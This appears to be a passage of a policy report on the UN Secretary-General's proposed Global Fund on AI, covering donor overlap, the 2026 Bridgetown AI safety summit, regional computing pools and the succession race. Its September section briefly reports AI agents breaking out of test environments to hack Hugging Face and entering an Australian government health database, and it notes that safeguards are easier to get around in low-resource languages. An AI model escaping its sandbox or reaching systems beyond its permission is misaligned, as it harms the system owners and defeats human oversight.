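A new fund might not bring in new money. Several donors already support more than one existing effort. Google has its own fund, joined the American partnership, helped launch LINGUA Africa and supports Current AI. Philanthropies linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, support Current AI and the Digital Cooperation Fund, and the Gates Foundation gives to the Digital Cooperation Fund and LINGUA Africa. If these donors have a fixed amount to spend on AI in poorer countries, contributing to the UN would mean giving less to something they already support.

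Guterres thought the growing number of funds created problems, including duplicated administration, competition between funds, poor fit with countries' needs and little agreement on what works. He also warned that pilots could multiply with nobody to expand the successful ones.

Duplication seems most obvious in African language data. Current AI and LINGUA Africa each support work on more than 50 African languages and varieties, and the Gates Foundation had already paid for recordings in 18. Some overlap is likely, but it may do no harm, since a recording of farmers and a set of labelled medical questions in the same language are both useful. Work would be wasted if two teams collected the same kind of data without sharing it. The funders can avoid that by sharing plans, without creating a new fund. At its launch, Current AI (2025) promised to work closely with the AI for Development Funders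 Collaborative, a group of donors. The coordination platform that Guterres proposed would do a similar job for more donors.

None of these funds has the task of bringing the least equipped countries up to a minimum level, and coordinating them would not help a country that none of them has chosen. Each has a sensible reason to choose other countries. Google wants to reach large numbers of learners, Current AI wants tools that many people can share, and an investor needs customers. Solomon Islands, with fewer than a million people spread over hundreds of islands, is a poor candidate on all three counts. Training from the UN-supported capacity network or from China's new organisation would meet only part of its needs.

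The argument for a UN fund is much stronger for the countries that other funders pass over than for developing countries in general, since some, such as India and Brazil, already attract investors and grants. A smaller fund limited to the overlooked countries would duplicate very little existing funding and could begin with a few hundred million dollars. But it would be harder to win support for, because large developing countries would get nothing from it and companies would see few future customers among the recipients.

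## August to December 2026: where the Fund stands

As of 5 December 2026, the Fund was still a proposal. News coverage since August shows no donor pledging a specific sum and no sign of the recommendations Guterres promised in Shanghai in July. In late November, a UN News report carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still said that he "has proposed" a fund.

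Some steps toward the Fund may have gone unreported. A large pledge is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because a government that promised $100 million would want people to know, but a small one might have. Diplomats can circulate a draft resolution for weeks before a reporter mentions it. The UN's trust fund office could also open an account for the Fund without announcing it, though an empty account would change little, as the Cali Fund shows.

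Some commentary makes the Fund sound further along than it is. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several initiatives that Guterres "announced" at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Eleven days later, Guterres was still promising recommendations for the Fund, though a reader of the paper could easily conclude that it had already opened. The paper comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that had sent proposals to the Advisory Body.

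### September: safety comes first

AI safety was much more prominent by September than it had been in New Delhi. As the General Assembly opened its session, the Scientific Panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts this case and a second one, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics.

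At a press conference on 16 September, six days before world leaders met in New York, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as existential threats. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He wanted guardrails to make AI safe, transparent and accountable, and he doubted that voluntary pauses in development would work if only a few countries observed them. "We need more than good intentions," he said, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

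Neither account mentions the Fund. Both are summaries, so the reporters may have left out a reference to it. But inequality was one of the three threats he named, and a $3 billion plan to reduce it would have been obvious to mention.

On 22 September, Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly. *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026) puts his call to regulate AI first among his themes. He told the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks and cooperate on testing. He also asked governments to prepare for "the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards an international framework for managing its risks.

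There are good reasons why safety might have displaced the Fund. Agents that break into government systems are a more urgent problem than a shortage of local data, and they worry rich countries too. Guterres could also propose a risk framework without asking anyone for billions of dollars. With just over three months left in office, he may have thought governments were more likely to start talks than to pay.

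### What developing countries asked for in September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, later said 135 leaders had mentioned it. But the developing countries that made the news wanted influence over the rules more than they wanted money.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council on 23 September that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected that they had too little part in writing the standards they receive. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the Assembly's debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. A Reuters report, published by Dunya News as *Developing nations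 demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), quotes both ministers but does not mention the Fund.

In May and July, the Group of 77 and China had asked for adequate and predictable financing. That request fits with the one for a say in how AI is governed, because a country needs people who understand AI before it can do much with that say. A ministry with two engineers can send someone to a meeting on testing standards, but it will struggle to check whether a proposed test works in its own languages. For donors, though, giving poorer countries a say is far cheaper than giving them computers, and a government could do only that and count it as an answer to both requests.

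Guterres compared AI with climate change, saying developing countries should have an equal voice on both. The comparison could have helped the Fund, because the climate negotiations gave developing countries both a say in the rules and dedicated funds, including the Green Climate Fund.

The Reuters report also cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. That economy produces roughly $2 trillion a year, so the gain would reach about $80 billion a year, more than 25 times the Fund's $3 billion target. The estimate holds only "under the right conditions". The World Bank, which is even more hopeful, names electricity, connectivity and skills as the gaps to close first, but only skills are clearly part of what Guterres wanted the Fund to buy.

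The United States had not softened its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Bridgetown: a framework, and a line about the Fund

On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement, but they expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit also had a round table on access, inclusion and languages, so it was a suitable occasion for any donor who wanted to support the Fund.

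At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply them. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Guterres wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Fund's only comparable deadline was a 2025 launch date, which governments removed from the Global Digital Compact.

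The UN News report on the summit lists the framework's six parts and mentions the Fund in half a sentence, saying that Guterres has proposed a "Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building" to narrow the gap in countries' ability to manage AI risks. In New Delhi he had called it a "Global Fund on AI" and argued that countries without investment would be shut out of the AI age. The new name may only be the reporter's wording. The Fund's purpose had changed more clearly, from helping countries benefit from AI to helping them protect themselves against it.

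This may be a better argument for raising money. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A rich country has little direct interest in whether Lesotho has good farming chatbots, but an attack that nobody stops in one country can spread to others. Norway and Finland sent ministers to Bridgetown, and their call for control of the most advanced models has the support of 32 states and the European Commission. Finland's transport ministry said the summit's message included more attention to sharing AI's benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Governments like these seem more likely than most to pay for a fund that combined safety testing with training.

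Mottley argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She also wanted governments to require, as a condition of buying a company's models, a "kill switch" that would let them cut off access in an emergency. To use such a switch well, officials in Barbados would have to notice that a model was misbehaving, know which hospitals and banks relied on it, and have something to replace it with. The Fund could pay for the staff and planning.

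Spending on safety could leave too little money for the Fund's other work. If donors supported the Fund mainly to stop cyberattacks, its committee might approve an incident team in every capital before paying for any recordings of Sesotho. Incident teams are useful, but they would not bring a country up to the minimum that Guterres described in 2025.

The day after Bridgetown, Guterres spoke to the Security Council about technology and conflict. He again called for the risk framework and said companies building AI had to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

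### New evidence on what to buy

The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel published a short brief on AI capacity-building. It describes how a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. All three options depend on data, suitable compute, skills and institutions, and the Panel thinks a country should choose based on the problem it wants to solve.

The brief's most useful findings for the Fund concern data. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but currently receive the least investment. The same speech recordings can train a farming assistant this year and a health service next year, whereas an hour of computing time can be used only once. The Panel also found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open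 models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data.

UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN innovation staff, adds that people can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. The Panel proposes that countries develop test questions with native speakers. This is one of the cheaper things the Fund could buy, since a few translators, doctors and teachers could write a useful first set within weeks.

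The Panel also observed that counts of computers, models and trained people are incomplete measures, which is a problem for the milestones Guterres suggested in 2025 for debt swaps. Its brief suggests that the Fund should prioritize data and skills over hardware.

### Shared processors for each region

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's report mentions no sum or deadline. A donor could respond to the Call either by paying into the Fund or by expanding its own programme.

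Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Engineers in Barbados, for example, might book time on machines in Jamaica over the internet.

If 15 Caribbean countries shared a cluster of 100 chips running all year, each would get about 58,000 GPU hours. That is more than the average of about 46,000 per African country, based on the estimate of 2.5 million for the continent's 54 countries. If the cluster cost $5 million to $10 million, each Caribbean country's share would be about $330,000 to $670,000. Buying each country its own cluster of that size would cost $75 million to $150 million.

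Six pools like this could serve about 90 countries for $30 million to $60 million, or 1 to 2 per cent of the Fund's target. This rough estimate is probably too low, because Ethiopia would need far more than Barbados and demand would grow as people learned to use the machines. But even at ten times the price, the pools would take up at most a fifth of the $3 billion. Basic computing power alone is therefore a weak reason for a fund of that size. Most of the money would have to go to training people, collecting data and running services for years.

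The pools would also be much narrower than the Fund, because they would not pay for teachers, language data or a national strategy. They are closer to the shared computers the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 than to Guterres's 2025 plan, which emphasised a minimum for each country. But they could be easier to finance, since a company can donate chips and a development bank can readily assess a data centre.

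Sharing computing power would also cause problems. Some countries do not allow patient records to leave their territory, so a hospital might be unable to use a pool abroad. A storm that broke an undersea cable could leave an island without access for days. The members would also have to agree which country hosted the machines, who went first when they were busy, and who paid for new chips in five years. Steering committees exist to settle such questions, so the pools could become one of the Fund's first projects. The pools could also go ahead without the Fund, and donors who had paid for them might then feel that they had done enough.

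### No successor yet

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 after ten years, and as of 4 December governments had not chosen his successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate, whom the General Assembly then appoints. To be recommended, a candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members.

The Council has held ten secret trial votes, in which members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. In the latest, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 encouragements, enough to win, but two permanent members discouraged her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight, one too few, and one permanent member discouraged her (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). The UN Charter has no procedure for what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN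 cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026). Some diplomats think a senior UN official could act as caretaker.

A caretaker would struggle to raise $3 billion. Donors would reasonably wait to find out whether the next Secretary-General wanted the Fund, and a caretaker could hardly promise the successor's support.

Guterres's permanent successor could drop the proposal without breaking any rule, and would not have to keep his $3 billion target or publish the promised recommendations. The proposal is based on Guterres's own call and on a request for financing options, which he answered in July 2025. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, however, will continue under any Secretary-General because they are based on a General Assembly resolution.

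The candidates to succeed Guterres have given few clues about their views on the Fund. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) covers two of their hearings in August. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to use the opportunities of AI and find new ways to finance the UN, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador spoke of protecting human dignity in the age of AI. The article does not record either of them mentioning the Fund.

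The two front-runners' backgrounds are only slightly more informative. Grynspan heads UNCTAD, the UN agency whose figures on unequal investment opened the Geneva discussion of the AI divide, so she would know the problem well. Nusseibeh's government, the United Arab Emirates, already gives to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund. But her appointment would not commit it to pay for anything, and the Charter forbids a Secretary-General to take instructions from any government.

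The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria shows how quickly such a fund can start with strong backing. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called for it in April 2001. The G8 group of major economies promised $1.3 billion in July, and the fund began work in January 2002, about nine months after Annan's call. Guterres's fund had no known pledge after nine and a half months. Annan had advantages that Guterres lacked, including American support, drugs known to work and five more years in office.

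### Chances in 2027

The Fund's first good opportunity in 2027 is the second Global Dialogue, in New York, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science and technology, which usually meets in May. Governments could discuss financing there and donors could announce pledges, but the co-chairs' summary is not binding. If Guterres or his successor has published recommendations by then, delegates would at least have a plan to comment on.

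The Assembly's next session, which opens in September 2027, matters more. Leaders are due to hold their four-yearly summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, which the Advisory Body wanted the Fund to serve. The Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact, in which it asked for financing options. The review would be a natural time to ask what became of those options, and to approve a fund, choose another option or drop the subject.

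Guterres's one-year deadline for the risk framework falls in November 2027, so the same diplomats may be negotiating both the framework and the Fund. The framework is meant to include help for countries that cannot apply it on their own, and supporters of the Fund could try to have the Fund named in the framework as the source of that help.

The Group of 77 has enough votes to pass a resolution creating the Fund, but the Fund would still need donors. Most governments settle their aid budgets months in advance, so if donors waited for a vote in late 2027, the first money would probably not arrive before 2028.
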